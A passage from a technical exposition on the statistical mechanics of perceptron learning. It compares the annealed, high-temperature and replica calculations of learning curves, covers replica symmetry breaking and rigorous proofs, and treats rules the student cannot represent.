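reaches for R below 1. In the high-temperature limit the denominator is βε_g, and the largest value is 1.696/β. (The literature usually quotes the scaled load as 1.69.) The table compares the two approximations, with the tail given as the value that αε_g approaches for continuous weights.

| β | Tail, high-temperature | Tail, annealed | Critical load, high-temperature | Critical load, annealed |
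|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.54 | 3.39 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.70 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| ∞ (T = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.448 |

At β = 0.1 the critical loads differ by about 4 per cent. At β = 1 the annealed theory requires 43 per cent more examples.

The annealed approximation makes two corrections to the high-temperature formula, with opposite effects on the critical load. Because 1−e^(−β) is smaller than β, each error carries a smaller penalty than in the high-temperature formula, which raises the critical load. But because −ln(1−x) is larger than x, the penalty grows more than proportionally with the error rate, which lowers the critical load. At β = 1, the first correction alone would give a critical load of 2.68, and the second reduces it to 2.43. The second correction also makes the jump slightly smaller. The error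 just before the jump is 0.30 at high temperature, 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.25 at T = 0.

For ±1 weights, the annealed critical load is an upper bound on the true one at any temperature. The perfect student contributes exactly 1 to Z, whatever the training set. Above the annealed critical load, the average total contribution of all the other students goes to zero as N grows. Since this contribution is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it is close to zero for almost every training set, so the perfect student has nearly all of the probability. The high-temperature values are not guaranteed to be upper bounds at finite β.

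In the tail for continuous weights, the annealed approximation gives N/(e^β − 1) remaining mistakes on the training set, compared with NT in the high-temperature limit. Both counts are independent of P. They are close when β is small, but at β = 1 the annealed count is 0.58N instead of N. In the tail, ε_g is larger than ε_t by the factor e^β, so at β = 1 the student gets new inputs wrong 2.7 times as often as training inputs.

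### A jump that the high-temperature limit misses

For the perceptron with ±1 weights and a linear output, the annealed free energy shows where the low-temperature jump comes from. Its derivative with respect to R vanishes when

αβ / [1 + 2β(1−R)] = artanh R.

The left side is the pull of the examples towards the teacher, and the right side is the pull of entropy away from it. At high temperature the denominator is close to 1, so the examples pull equally hard at every R and the only solution is R = tanh(βα). At low temperature their pull on a student at R = 0 is weaker by a factor of 1+2β than their pull on a nearly perfect student. The pull therefore grows as the student improves, which makes further improvement easier.

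The pull on a poor student is weak because of the squared error. Such a student makes a large error on most inputs, and for these exp(−βε) is almost zero. The average of exp(−βε) therefore comes mostly from the few inputs on which the student is nearly right, and the number of these changes only slightly when the student gets somewhat better or worse.

Below T ≈ 0.40, the feedback is strong enough to give the annealed free energy two competing minima. At T = 0.2, the deeper minimum switches from one to the other at about 0.63 examples per weight, and the error falls from 0.56 to 0.005, on a scale where a student with R = 0 has an error of 1. The high-error state remains metastable up to about 0.70 examples per weight.

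Unlike the perceptron with a sign output, this one does not jump to perfection. After the transition the error decays as

ε_g ≈ 2e^(−2βα),

the same exponential as in the high-temperature limit. This is the sequence that Seung and colleagues reported in 1991. Their simulations agreed with it qualitatively, so the jump is not a product of the averaging.

### What decides the shape of the tail

All these perceptrons learn realizable rules, and their errors go to zero in quite different ways. The difference lies in how many students are almost perfect. For small errors the annealed energy term is proportional to αε, so

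βf ≈ cαε − s(ε),

where c is 1−e^(−β) for right-or-wrong errors and β for the squared error. The entropy s(ε) near ε = 0 decides the rest.

Suppose that the entropy rises from zero as a power of the error, s ∝ ε^y. If y is less than 1, the slope of the entropy at ε = 0 is infinite. The entropy term then dominates close to the teacher, and the student cannot be perfect at any finite load. Setting the derivative of βf to zero gives an error proportional to α^(−1/(1−y)), which falls as 1/α² for y = 1/2. If y is greater than 1, the slope is zero and the energy term dominates close to the teacher. The perfect student is then a minimum of βf at any nonzero load, and the typical student reaches it in a jump.

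The case y = 1 lies on the boundary, and how the error decays there depends on whether the entropy contains a logarithm. Without one, the energy and entropy terms have the same form, and the error goes continuously to zero at a finite load. If the entropy is −ε ln ε, its slope diverges only logarithmically as ε goes to zero, and the error decays exponentially.

| Entropy near zero error | Learning curve | Perceptron with this behaviour |
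|---|---|---|
| ln ε | 1/α | continuous weights, sign output |
| ε^y with 0 < y < 1 | α^(−1/(1−y)) | – |
| ε | falls linearly to zero at a critical load | – |
| −ε ln ε | exponential decay | ±1 weights, linear output |
| ε^y with y > 1, with or without a logarithm | jump to zero | ±1 weights, sign output |

Seung and colleagues proposed a classification of this kind in 1992 for realizable rules in general, and Haussler and colleagues later extended it to unrealizable rules. All rows of the table except the first come from Haussler and colleagues, written here for a realizable rule. For the last row, they also require that there not be exponentially many students with zero error.

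The classification depends on the accuracy of the annealed approximation. Seung and colleagues compared the annealed theory with the replica calculation for perceptrons and assumed that it would work equally well for networks with several layers. The classification also describes only how the error approaches zero. For example, the perceptron with a linear output belongs in the row for exponential decay, although at low temperature its curve has a large jump before the error approaches zero.

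### Counting survivors: the rigorous version

Haussler and colleagues showed that the annealed calculation can be made into a theorem at zero temperature. They consider a finite class of functions that contains the target, and any learning algorithm that outputs a function with no training errors, so they don't need a Gibbs distribution.

A function with generalization error ε is consistent with all P random examples with probability (1−ε)^P. By the union bound, the probability that at least one function with error above some level is consistent with the examples is at most the sum of these probabilities over all such functions. The sum is also the average number of consistent functions above that level, which is the annealed partition function at T = 0 restricted to functions with error above that level.

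Instead of lumping all these functions together, as the standard argument does, Haussler and colleagues group them into shells of equal error. If a shell with error ε contains exp(N s(ε)) functions, it contributes

exp{N [s(ε) + α ln(1−ε)]}

to the sum. The bracket is minus the annealed free energy at T = 0. Where it is negative, the average number of survivors in the shell goes to zero as N grows.

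The learning curve is found by plotting the entropy s(ε) and the energy −α ln(1−ε) against ε and locating their rightmost crossing, ε*. The theorem is that, with probability approaching 1 as N grows, every function consistent with the αN examples has an error of at most ε* plus an arbitrarily small margin. The theorem requires the number of shells to grow more slowly than exponentially with N. The ±1 perceptron meets this condition because it has only one shell for each possible number of wrong weights.

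The largest error at which the energy and entropy curves cross bounds the error of the worst consistent student, while the minimum of the annealed free energy gives the error of a typical one. For the ±1 perceptron at α = 0.7, the bound is 0.60 and the annealed estimate is 0.38. The gap narrows as α grows. At α = 1.448 the curves just touch at an error of 0.254, and for larger α they meet only at zero error.

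So above 1.448 examples per weight, any algorithm that fits all the examples has found the teacher. Haussler and colleagues note that Gardner and Derrida already knew this critical value, and that the new result is a bound on the entire learning curve. For a perceptron with 10,000 weights, the critical value corresponds to about 14,500 examples. The standard bound requires about 1.1 million to guarantee the same result, because it falls only as N ln 2/P and must drop below the smallest possible nonzero error, about 2/(π√N).

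The union bound is tight when no two functions can survive on the same training set, but similar students tend to survive together, which distorts the average as before. At α = 1.3 and N = 1000, about 10²⁰ imperfect students get every example right on average. The replica calculation puts the jump at α = 1.245, so it predicts that only the teacher survives on a typical training set of this size. The average is so large because huge numbers of students survive together on rare training sets.

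### When N is the wrong unit, and when there are several jumps

The number of examples needed can grow more slowly than N. Haussler and colleagues give an example with N random yes/no inputs, in which each function is a conjunction such as "inputs 1, 4 and 7 are all yes". Let the target be the function that always answers yes. Each example rules out every conjunction that contains an input that is no, which eliminates about half of the remaining inputs. After roughly log₂N examples, only the target is left. With 1000 inputs that is about 10 examples, whereas the standard bound requires more than 1000.

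The shell calculation predicts this correctly if we measure the number of examples in units of log₂N, giving no generalization below one unit and perfect generalization above it. If the target instead always outputs "no", the bound falls only slowly, roughly as (log α)/α in the same units, even though the function class and the inputs are the same. In the ±1 perceptron, by contrast, every teacher gives the same curve.

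Entropy curves with several humps lead to several jumps in the bound. A hump is a large population of functions with similar errors, and the bound drops each time the examples have eliminated the remaining population with the highest error. A small hump can fail to produce its own jump if the examples needed to eliminate a large population at high error have already eliminated the smaller one at medium error. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing.

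Haussler and colleagues point out that a jump in their upper bound does not prove that the actual error jumps. Martin and Mahoney make the converse point that the smooth bounds of the usual worst-case theory do not imply a smooth learning curve. To show that curves with jumps do occur, Haussler and colleagues construct a class of functions for nearly any given entropy curve. In that class, with a probability that does not vanish for large N, some consistent function has an error at least as large as the rightmost crossing of s(ε) with the line 2αε. This line is close enough to −α ln(1−ε) to produce the same kinds of jumps. The constructed classes are artificial, though, so they give little evidence of how often such curves arise in practice.

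### What the theorem leaves out

Using the bound requires knowing s(ε), which depends on the input distribution and usually on the target. Haussler and colleagues therefore call their theory descriptive rather than prescriptive. Langford and McAllester (2004), in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, avoid this requirement with a variant that sorts the functions by their observable training errors. Their bound on a function's generalization error requires only its training error and the histogram of training errors in the class. In most cases it is much tighter than a bound based only on the training error and the number of functions.

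The restriction to finite classes is more serious because it excludes the perceptron with continuous weights. For that perceptron, the sum over functions is infinite, so the union bound is useless. The annealed approximation avoids this problem by measuring the volume of the surviving students instead of counting them. But even a tiny volume contains infinitely many students, and an algorithm might pick any of them.

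Haussler and colleagues suggested covering the infinite class with a finite grid of functions and applying the theorem to the grid. A finer grid contains a function closer to the target but also more functions for the examples to eliminate, so the best spacing depends on the number of examples. They did not regard this as the definitive solution, but they also saw less need for one, because they knew of no natural infinite class whose learning curve was not a power law, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory might be good enough for power laws.

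## The replica calculation and what it assumes

The annealed approximation puts the jump of the ±1 perceptron too late because rare training sets dominate the average of Z. The replica method averages ln Z instead. It uses the averages of integer powers of Z, which are hardly more difficult to calculate than ⟨Z⟩, but its last step is hard to justify.

*Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) applied the replica method to a perceptron that learns from noisy examples. Lucibello and Malatesta work through the calculation line by line for weights of ±1 at zero temperature in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). The derivation below follows the same steps but allows any temperature and starts with continuous weights, for which the algebra is shorter.

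### n students with one training set

The starting point is the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (1/n) ln⟨Zⁿ⟩ for n → 0.

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is a product of n integrals over weights, one for each of n copies of the student. Physicists call the copies replicas. They all have the same training set and are otherwise independent. Because the P examples are independent too, each contributes the same factor to the average:

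⟨Zⁿ⟩ = ∫ dμ(w₁) … dμ(wₙ) ⟨exp(−β(ε₁ + … + εₙ))⟩^P,

where ε_a is the error of student a on one random example. With n = 1 this is the annealed partition function. With more students, the average has to take into account that they all face the same example.

The errors depend only on the signs of the weighted sums x_a = w_a·ξ/√N and y = v·ξ/√N, which physicists call fields. For large N the fields are again jointly Gaussian, with covariances

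R_a = w_a·v/N and q_ab = w_a·w_b/N.

The replica calculation introduces a new quantity, the overlap q between two students. It then assumes replica symmetry, meaning that every student has the same overlap R with the teacher and every pair of students has the same overlap q. This is the assumption most likely to fail, although it seems plausible because the students are interchangeable copies.

### The average over one example

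Fields with equal covariances split into a shared part and a private part,

x_a = √q t + √(1−q) z_a,

where t and all the z_a are independent standard Gaussian variables. Once t is fixed, the students' fields are independent of one another.

Suppose the teacher's output is +1 (the other case is the mirror image). Write H(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. A student is then right with probability H(−√(q/(1−q)) t), so the average of exp(−βε) over the private part is

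g(t) = e^(−β) + (1−e^(−β)) H(−√(q/(1−q)) t).

For n students it is g(t)ⁿ. Given t, the teacher's output is +1 with probability H(−Rt/√(q−R²)). The factor for one example is therefore

2 ∫Dt H(−Rt/√(q−R²)) g(t)ⁿ,

where ∫Dt stands for the average over t. For small n, gⁿ is about 1 + n ln g, and the logarithm of the whole factor becomes n times

G_E = 2 ∫Dt H(−Rt/√(q−R²)) ln g(t).

The annealed approximation averages over everything and then takes the logarithm. The replica calculation takes the logarithm after averaging over the private parts but before averaging over t.

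### The volume of n students

The entropy for continuous weights is again half the logarithm of a determinant. The matrix of overlaps now has n+1 rows, one for the teacher and n for the students, and its determinant is

(1−q)^(n−1) [1 − q + n(q−R²)].

For n = 1 this gives 1−R², as before. Dividing half its logarithm by n and letting n go to zero gives

G_S = ½ ln(1−q) + (q−R²)/(2(1−q)).

For weights of ±1, Lucibello and Malatesta count the students with the help of two auxiliary variables, R̂ and q̂:

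G_S = −½q̂(1−q) − RR̂ + ∫Dz ln[2 cosh(√q̂ z + R̂)].

R̂ is the strength of the pull towards the teacher's weights. q̂ is the strength of a random pull, different for each weight but the same for all students, that comes from the accidents of the particular training set. For both kinds of weights, the free energy per weight is

βf = −G_S − αG_E.

### Why the stationary point is a maximum in q

In the earlier calculations, the typical student was at the minimum of βf. In the replica calculation, βf is still minimized over R, but not over q. For continuous weights with R fixed at 0.5, the entropy term contributes −G_S to βf. This contribution is 0.144 at q = 0.25, 0.097 at q = 0.5 and −0.307 at q = 0.75, and it falls without limit as q approaches 1. Minimizing over q would therefore always give identical students, even without any training examples. The correct solution for the entropy term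 alone is the stationary point, q = R² = 0.25, where −G_S is largest.

The reversal comes from the number of pairs of students, n(n−1)/2, which is negative for n between 0 and 1 and about −n/2 close to zero. Each pair contributes to the exponent of ⟨Zⁿ⟩, so a negative number of pairs turns a maximum of the exponent into a minimum. One therefore finds the q that makes βf stationary for each R, and then minimizes βf over R. If there are several solutions, only the minimization over R decides between them.

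### What the simpler theories leave out

For small β, ln g(t) is −β times the probability that a student is wrong given t. Averaged over t, this is −βε_g, whatever the value of q. Since q then appears only in the entropy term, the stationary point is q = R², which turns G_S into ½ ln(1−R²). With a = βα the result is

βf = aε_g(R) − s(R),

the free energy of the high-temperature limit. For ±1 weights the same argument gives q̂ = 0 and R = tanh R̂, and G_S becomes the entropy of mixing. A value of q = R² means that two students have nothing in common beyond their resemblance to the teacher. At high temperature, the accidents of the training set leave no trace in the weights.

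The overlap q first appears at the next order in β. The replica free energy has a term ½αβ² times the probability that two students both get the same example wrong. The annealed free energy has ε_g² in place of that probability, as if the two students' mistakes were independent.

For example, if two students have an overlap of 0.5 with the teacher and with each other, all three weight vectors are at 60 degrees to one another, and each student gets two thirds of random inputs right. Both students are right on half of the inputs, compared with 4/9 if their errors were independent. The ratio is 9/8 for one example, so the probability that both students get 1000 random examples right is about 10⁵¹ times what it would be with independent errors.

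Some of this correlation would exist even if the students were similar only because they resemble the same teacher. Inputs close to the teacher's dividing plane are hard for every student, so at q = R² = 0.25 both students are right on 45.7 per cent of inputs, compared with 44.4 per cent if their errors were independent. The annealed approximation leaves out both this effect and the extra similarity that comes from sharing a training set.

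### Zero temperature with continuous weights

At T = 0 and with a realizable rule, solving the equations always gives q = R. As Lucibello and Malatesta explain, this is because the teacher has the same distribution as a Gibbs student, so on average a student resembles the teacher exactly as much as it resembles another student. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition. It reduces the saddle-point equations, the conditions for a stationary βf, to two. One is the same for both kinds of weights:

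R̂ = α/(π√(1−R²)) · ∫Dz 1/H(√(R/(1+R)) z).

The other converts the pull R̂ into an overlap:

- continuous weights: R = R̂/(1+R̂)
- weights of ±1: R = ∫Dz tanh(√R̂ z + R̂)

For continuous weights close to the teacher, the integral in the first equation tends to 3.20. With R̂ ≈ 1/(1−R) and ε_g ≈ √(2(1−R))/π, this gives

ε_g ≈ 2/(3.20 α) ≈ 0.625/α.

The annealed tail is 1/α. The table compares the number of examples per weight that the two calculations require for a given error.

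| Error ε_g | Replica | Annealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 1.87 | 2.36 |
| 0.10 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 18.8 |
| near 0 | 0.625/ε_g | 1/ε_g |

Seung and colleagues judge the simpler theories favourably, which is fair for the shape of the learning curve. But someone who used the annealed theory to decide how much data to collect would overestimate the amount by up to 60 per cent, and the error is largest in the tail of the curve.

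The replica solution also gives the gain from averaging students. The average of all students in the version space has an overlap of R with the teacher and a squared length per weight of q = R, so its overlap after normalization is √R. At large α, averaging reduces the error by a factor of √2, to about 0.44/α.

### Zero temperature with weights of ±1

At T = 0, −βf is the logarithm, per weight, of the number of students that get every training example right. It starts at ln 2 and falls as the training set grows. Lucibello and Malatesta find that it reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245, with an error of about 0.26 just before that point. At larger α, the solution with R below 1 has negative entropy, which would mean fewer than one student, so the typical state is instead the perfect student, whose entropy is exactly zero.

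Scardecchia gives the same threshold. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives 1.249. Solving the two equations above numerically gives 1.245, and the difference has no practical importance.

The annealed value is 1.448, about 16 per cent higher than the replica threshold. The information-theoretic lower limit is 1, because each label carries at most one bit and the teacher has N one-bit weights. At the replica threshold, each label has supplied about 0.8 bits on average.

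The poor state remains as a metastable solution up to α ≈ 1.49, where its error has fallen to about 0.15. In the annealed calculation it lasts until about 1.73. Zdeborová (2018) reports in *Statistical Physics of Learning a Rule* that this branch with negative entropy, which earlier papers had dismissed as unphysical, correctly predicts the error of the approximate message passing algorithm. The algorithm starts to find the teacher at α ≈ 1.493. Between 1.245 and 1.493, the examples determine the teacher, but the algorithm doesn't find it.

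### Four assumptions

The derivation uses four assumptions, and they can fail separately.

The calculation assumes that the fields are Gaussian, which requires each field to be a sum of many comparable, independent terms. The perceptron that compares two ten-digit binary numbers violates this condition, because a few leading digits dominate the teacher's field.

The free energy is self-averaging. In a spin glass of N spins, the energy per spin differs between samples by about 1/√N, according to Mézard (2023) in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*. But the distribution of overlaps between configurations is not self-averaging at low temperature, where it varies from sample to sample however large the system is.

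The replica calculation assumes that the two limits can be exchanged. The identity for ⟨ln Z⟩ requires n → 0 at fixed N, followed by N → ∞. The calculation takes N → ∞ first, because one set of overlaps dominates the integral only in that limit. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, considers this exchange even more delicate than the other formal steps.

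Exchanging the limits fails in the earlier example, where Z was e^(−2N) for nearly all training sets and e^(−N) for one set in N. At any fixed n above zero, the exceptional sets dominate ⟨Zⁿ⟩ once N is large, so (1/N) ln⟨Zⁿ⟩ tends to −n. Dividing by n gives −1, although the typical value of (1/N) ln Z is −2. The exchange would have been safe if the exceptional sets had a probability of e^(−cN), with c > 0 fixed, because the typical sets would then dominate for any n below c.

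The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which is a convenient way to fill in the matrix of overlaps between replicas. For trained networks, this means that two students drawn independently from the Gibbs distribution for the same training set practically always have the same overlap q. Chatterjee uses this concentration of the overlap to define replica symmetry in the rigorous theory.

### The stability test

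De Almeida and Thouless devised a test of replica symmetry in 1978 for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other. The test starts from the solution in which all pairs of students have the same overlap q. It then slightly raises the overlap of some pairs and lowers that of others, keeping the sum of each student's overlaps with the rest fixed. If the second-order change in the exponent has the wrong sign, the symmetric solution is unstable, and the true solution must have unequal overlaps.

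For the perceptron with continuous weights, the condition for stability is

Λ = α(1−q)² ⟨(d² ln g/dh²)²⟩ < 1,

where h = √q t is the shared part of the field and the average over t is the one in G_E. For ±1 weights, the average of [1 − tanh²(√q̂ z + R̂)]² replaces (1−q)².

One can read Λ as a measure of how a disturbance spreads. A small change in the field on one example shifts the weights, which changes the fields on other examples, which shifts the weights again. If Λ is below 1, the disturbance dies out.

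At T = 0, Λ is 0.28 for continuous weights at α = 1.04 and approaches 0.50 at large α, so the replica-symmetric curve passes the stability test. Geometry gives another reason to trust the curve. Each example confines the student to one half of the sphere, and an intersection of half-spheres is convex, so the version space is connected and can't split into separate clusters.

With ±1 weights, Λ reaches 1 at α ≈ 1.49, exactly where the poor state ends. The test therefore does not detect a problem at α = 1.245, where the entropy of that state becomes negative. It only examines small changes in the overlaps, so it can miss a solution with very different overlaps. Negative entropy is a separate warning sign, and it is often more useful for discrete weights.

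### When students fall into clusters

If replica symmetry fails, the Gibbs distribution consists of many clusters of students separated by improbable weight settings. Two students from the same cluster have a larger overlap (q₁) than two from different clusters (q₀), so a histogram of the overlaps of many randomly drawn pairs has two peaks instead of one.

Giorgio Parisi found a way to include this in the replica calculation. He divided the n copies into blocks of m, with overlap q₁ inside a block and q₀ between blocks. As n goes to zero, m becomes a number between 0 and 1, and 1−m is the probability that two randomly drawn students belong to the same cluster. Physicists call this one-step replica symmetry breaking. One step is not enough for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where the clusters contain smaller clusters, and so on without end, and the two peaks become a continuous range of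 overlaps.

With ±1 weights the clusters can shrink to single points. Scardecchia notes that typical students in the version space are isolated, and that the teacher is also isolated and looks no different from them. Moving from one to another requires changing many weights and making training errors on the way. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), this point-like clustering leaves the free energy the same with and without one step of symmetry breaking, although the entropies differ. That explains how a calculation that leaves out the clusters can still give the correct threshold.

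It also makes training slow. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that the perfect student coexists with a metastable spin-glass state over a range of training-set sizes. Barbier and colleagues report that Sompolinsky's group argued that such states exist at least up to α ≈ 1.628, well beyond the α at which the replica-symmetric poor state ends.

Assuming replica symmetry can give an impossible value for the number of random labels a ±1 perceptron can store. The replica-symmetric equations for q in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) have the same form for this problem, without the teacher. Following their solution until all students coincide gives a capacity of 4/π ≈ 1.27 labels per weight, but N one-bit weights can't store more than N bits. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard instead took the capacity to be the point where the entropy reaches zero, and obtained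 0.833. At that load, two typical solutions still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights.

Botelho, Mattos and Caticha (2000), in *Variational studies and replica symmetry breaking in the generalization problem*, got a similarly impossible result in a learning problem. They looked for the training energy that would make a ±1 student generalize best. Assuming replica symmetry, they calculated a jump to perfect generalization at 0.53 examples per weight, which is impossible because it is below the information limit of 1. The replica-symmetric solution failed the stability test even for the smallest training sets. With one step of symmetry breaking, they obtained a family of training energies that generalize better than the Gibbs student before the jump, but the better ones reach perfect generalization later. They left open whether even this solution was globally correct.

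Replica symmetry breaking can also change the exponent of the learning curve's power-law tail. In *Asymptotic behaviour in learning from stochastic examples*, Uezu and Kabashima (1996) found that when labels are partly random, one step of symmetry breaking gives a different exponent from the replica-symmetric solution. They also found that the new exponent agrees with an independent calculation for a one-dimensional learner. Seung and colleagues found spin-glass phases for rules the student cannot represent.

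### What mathematicians have proved

Barbier and colleagues proved the replica-symmetric formula for a large class of single-layer models in 2017, in work published in 2019. The theorem gives the limit of the average of ln Z/N as

sup over q, inf over r, of f_RS(q, r),

where q is the overlap and r is the auxiliary variable called R̂ above. So the correct value is again a saddle point and not a minimum in all directions. The inputs must be independent, with mean zero, variance one and a bounded third moment. The teacher's weights must be independent draws from a known distribution, and the student must use the true distribution of weights and the true amount of noise in the labels.

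Both zero-temperature perceptrons above satisfy these conditions. The one with ±1 weights does so directly, and for the one with continuous weights, one can take the teacher's weights to be Gaussian, because only their direction affects the sign and all directions are equally likely. The theorem also shows that the overlap of a random student with the teacher converges to the predicted value, except possibly at isolated loads such as the transition. The tail of 0.625/α and the jump at 1.245 therefore come from a proved formula, although the numbers themselves were obtained by evaluating it numerically.

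The proof replaces replicas with a continuous path from the original problem to a large set of independent problems, each with a single unknown, for which ln Z is easy to calculate. Along the path, the free energy changes by a known amount plus a remainder that depends on how much the overlap fluctuates. Earlier proofs of this kind fixed the path in advance. Barbier and colleagues adapt it to the average overlap at each point, which makes the remainder vanish. They need the Nishimori condition to show that the overlap hardly fluctuates, and they state that the formula fails without this condition.

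This excludes most of the finite-temperature theory. A Gibbs student at inverse temperature β is the correct Bayesian learner when labels are wrong with probability 1/(1+e^β), which is 27 per cent at β = 1. If all the labels are correct, the student's noise model is wrong, so q no longer equals R and the theorem does not apply.

Michel Talagrand's results do not need a matching teacher. *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) summarizes them for ±1 weights and random labels, where the replica-symmetric formula is correct if α is below some small positive value. Talagrand calls this a high-temperature regime, but it has few examples per weight, whereas the high-temperature limit has infinitely many. In both, the random choice of training examples has little effect on the free energy, because there are few examples in Talagrand's regime and each example counts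 for very little in the limit. Chatterjee also recounts Talagrand's 2006 proof that replica symmetry breaking, in Parisi's scheme of clusters within clusters, gives the correct free energy for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, for which Parisi invented it.

The random-label capacity of 0.833 took longer to prove. Lucibello and Malatesta date the proof to 2024, but Nakajima points out that both the lower bound, by Jian Ding and Nike Sun, and the upper bound, by Brice Huang, still depended on unproved analytic conditions. With help from GPT-5, Nakajima proved without numerical checks that the replica-symmetric equations have exactly one solution below 4/π and none above. In July 2026, *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verified the remaining numerical conditions. Anthropic's model Fable 5 developed most of the mathematical argument and wrote most of the code, and OpenAI's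 Codex audited the result. OpenAI released a preprint on the free energy of the same perceptron in September, and *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (2026), written with the help of GPT-6 Astra, followed in October.

The capacity proof does not cover generalization, but it confirms the zero-entropy criterion in a case without a matching teacher, where the theorem of Barbier and colleagues gives no guarantee.

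## Rules the student cannot represent: where the shortcuts fail

Most of the rules so far were realizable. A rule is unrealizable if no setting of the student's weights reproduces it, so even the best student has a generalization error ε_min above zero. Seung and colleagues found in 1992 that the high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation generally give the wrong shape for the learning curve of such rules. They also found that the generalization error can fall as the temperature rises, and that unrealizable rules can have genuine spin-glass phases, in which the best students form clusters separated by high barriers.

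### Where the remaining error comes from

Label noise is the most familiar source of rules the student cannot represent. Schottky and Krey distinguish two kinds in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* (1997). Output noise flips every label with the same probability. Input noise adds a Gaussian random number to the teacher's weighted sum before the teacher takes the sign, so it mostly flips the labels of inputs close to the teacher's dividing plane.

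A teacher with a different architecture can have the same effect. Sporre gives the teacher M inputs and lets the student see only N of them. The unseen inputs add up to a Gaussian variable, so the student faces input noise. With γ = √(N/M), the generalization error is

ε_g = arccos(γR)/π,

where R is the overlap between the student's weights and the visible part of the teacher's. Even at R = 1 the error is arccos(γ)/π. A teacher with just 1 per cent more inputs than the student already leaves an error of 3.2 per cent.

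Restrictions on the student's weights are a third source of unlearnability. Watkin (1993), in *Optimal Learning with a Neural Network*, calls the "mismatched weight" problem a well-known unlearnable case. For example, if the teacher's weights are Gaussian and the student's must be ±1, the student does best by copying the signs of the teacher's weights. This gives an overlap of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and an error of 21 per cent, however many examples the student gets.

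Martin and Mahoney model noise in the data as a reduction of the effective load, as if the student had fewer examples. This works for output noise, where Schottky and Krey find that the error measured against the noise-free teacher still falls as 1/α, with a larger prefactor. With input noise, the same error falls as 1/√α, and rescaling α cannot turn one curve into the other. The decay is slower because input noise makes labels almost random near the dividing plane, where the inputs would otherwise locate the plane most precisely.

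### What the annealed student minimises

With unlimited data, the energy term outweighs the entropy and the training error per example converges to its average, so the student minimises ⟨ε⟩. In the annealed approximation, the student minimises −ln⟨exp(−βε)⟩ instead. If the rule is realizable, the perfect student minimises both expressions, because it has ε = 0 on every input and neither expression can fall below zero. The two minima can lie far apart when the rule is unrealizable.

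A student with a single adjustable number is enough to show this. Let the student output a constant w, whatever the input, and let the targets y be 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. With the error ½(w−y)², the average error is smallest at the mean of the targets, w = 0.4. The annealed student maximises

0.6 exp(−βw²/2) + 0.4 exp(−β(1−w)²/2),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

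w/(1−w) = (2/3) exp[β(w−½)].

As β → 0 the exponential tends to 1 and w to 0.4, so the two agree at high temperature. At low temperature they do not:

| β | Annealed w | Average error at this w |
|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.400 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.198 |

The annealed w is the fraction of ones among the targets after each target is weighted by exp(−βε). At β = 10 the student's error on a target of 1 is so large that ones make up only 0.5 per cent of the weighted targets, compared with 40 per cent before weighting. Rare training sets with very few ones dominate the average of Z, however large P is, so more data doesn't bring the annealed student closer to 0.4.

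The table also shows the annealed error falling as the temperature rises. This effect is false, because the true student's error with unlimited data is 0.4 at any temperature.

For some unrealizable rules, the student that minimizes the annealed energy also minimizes the generalization error ε_g. This happens when an answer is either right or wrong, because the annealed energy −ln[1−(1−e^(−β))ε_g] then rises with ε_g. It also happens when the difference between output and label is Gaussian with mean zero, because its variance then determines both ε_g and the annealed energy. The two minimizers can differ when the shape of the error distribution varies from student to student.

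The annealed approximation fails when a linear student learns from a teacher that outputs only a sign. If the teacher has length 1, the best linear student points in the same direction and has length √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, with a squared error of 0.182. At low temperature the annealed student has the right direction but length 1, which raises the error to 0.202. Marion and Saad (1994), in *Hyperparameters Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule*, found a related problem for linear students with a nonlinear teacher. In that case the evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its training data, is a misleading guide to the training settings that generalize best.

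### A linear student with noisy labels

The annealed approximation can also give the exact generalization error but a badly wrong training error. One example is a linear student with unconstrained weights w that learns from a linear teacher with weights v, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the labels. The squared weight error is D = |w−v|²/N. On clean labels the generalization error is proportional to D, as *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* also derives for a linear student and teacher.

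On a random example, the student's output differs from the noisy label by a Gaussian variable of variance D+σ². Students with a given D lie on a sphere of radius √(ND) around the teacher, so their entropy is ½ ln D plus a constant. The annealed free energy is therefore

βf = (α/2) ln[1 + β(D+σ²)] − ½ ln D.

Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives αβD = 1 + β(D+σ²), and hence, for α > 1,

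D = (σ²+T)/(α−1).

The derivative of βf with respect to β, divided by α, is the annealed training error:

ε_t = T(T+ασ²) / [2α(T+σ²)].

The exact calculation uses the matrix A = (1/N) Σ ξξᵀ, summed over the training inputs. The energy is quadratic in the weights and has its minimum at the least-squares solution, so the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian around that solution with covariance T·A⁻¹. Label noise displaces the least-squares solution from the teacher, with covariance σ²·A⁻¹. Adding the two covariances gives D = (σ²+T)·tr(A⁻¹)/N. For random inputs and large N, tr(A⁻¹)/N tends to 1/(α−1), which gives the same D as before.

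The training error comes out differently. Least squares uses N of the P examples' degrees of freedom to fit noise, which leaves an error of ½σ²(1−1/α) per example. The thermal motion of N weights adds an energy of T/2 per weight, or T/(2α) per example:

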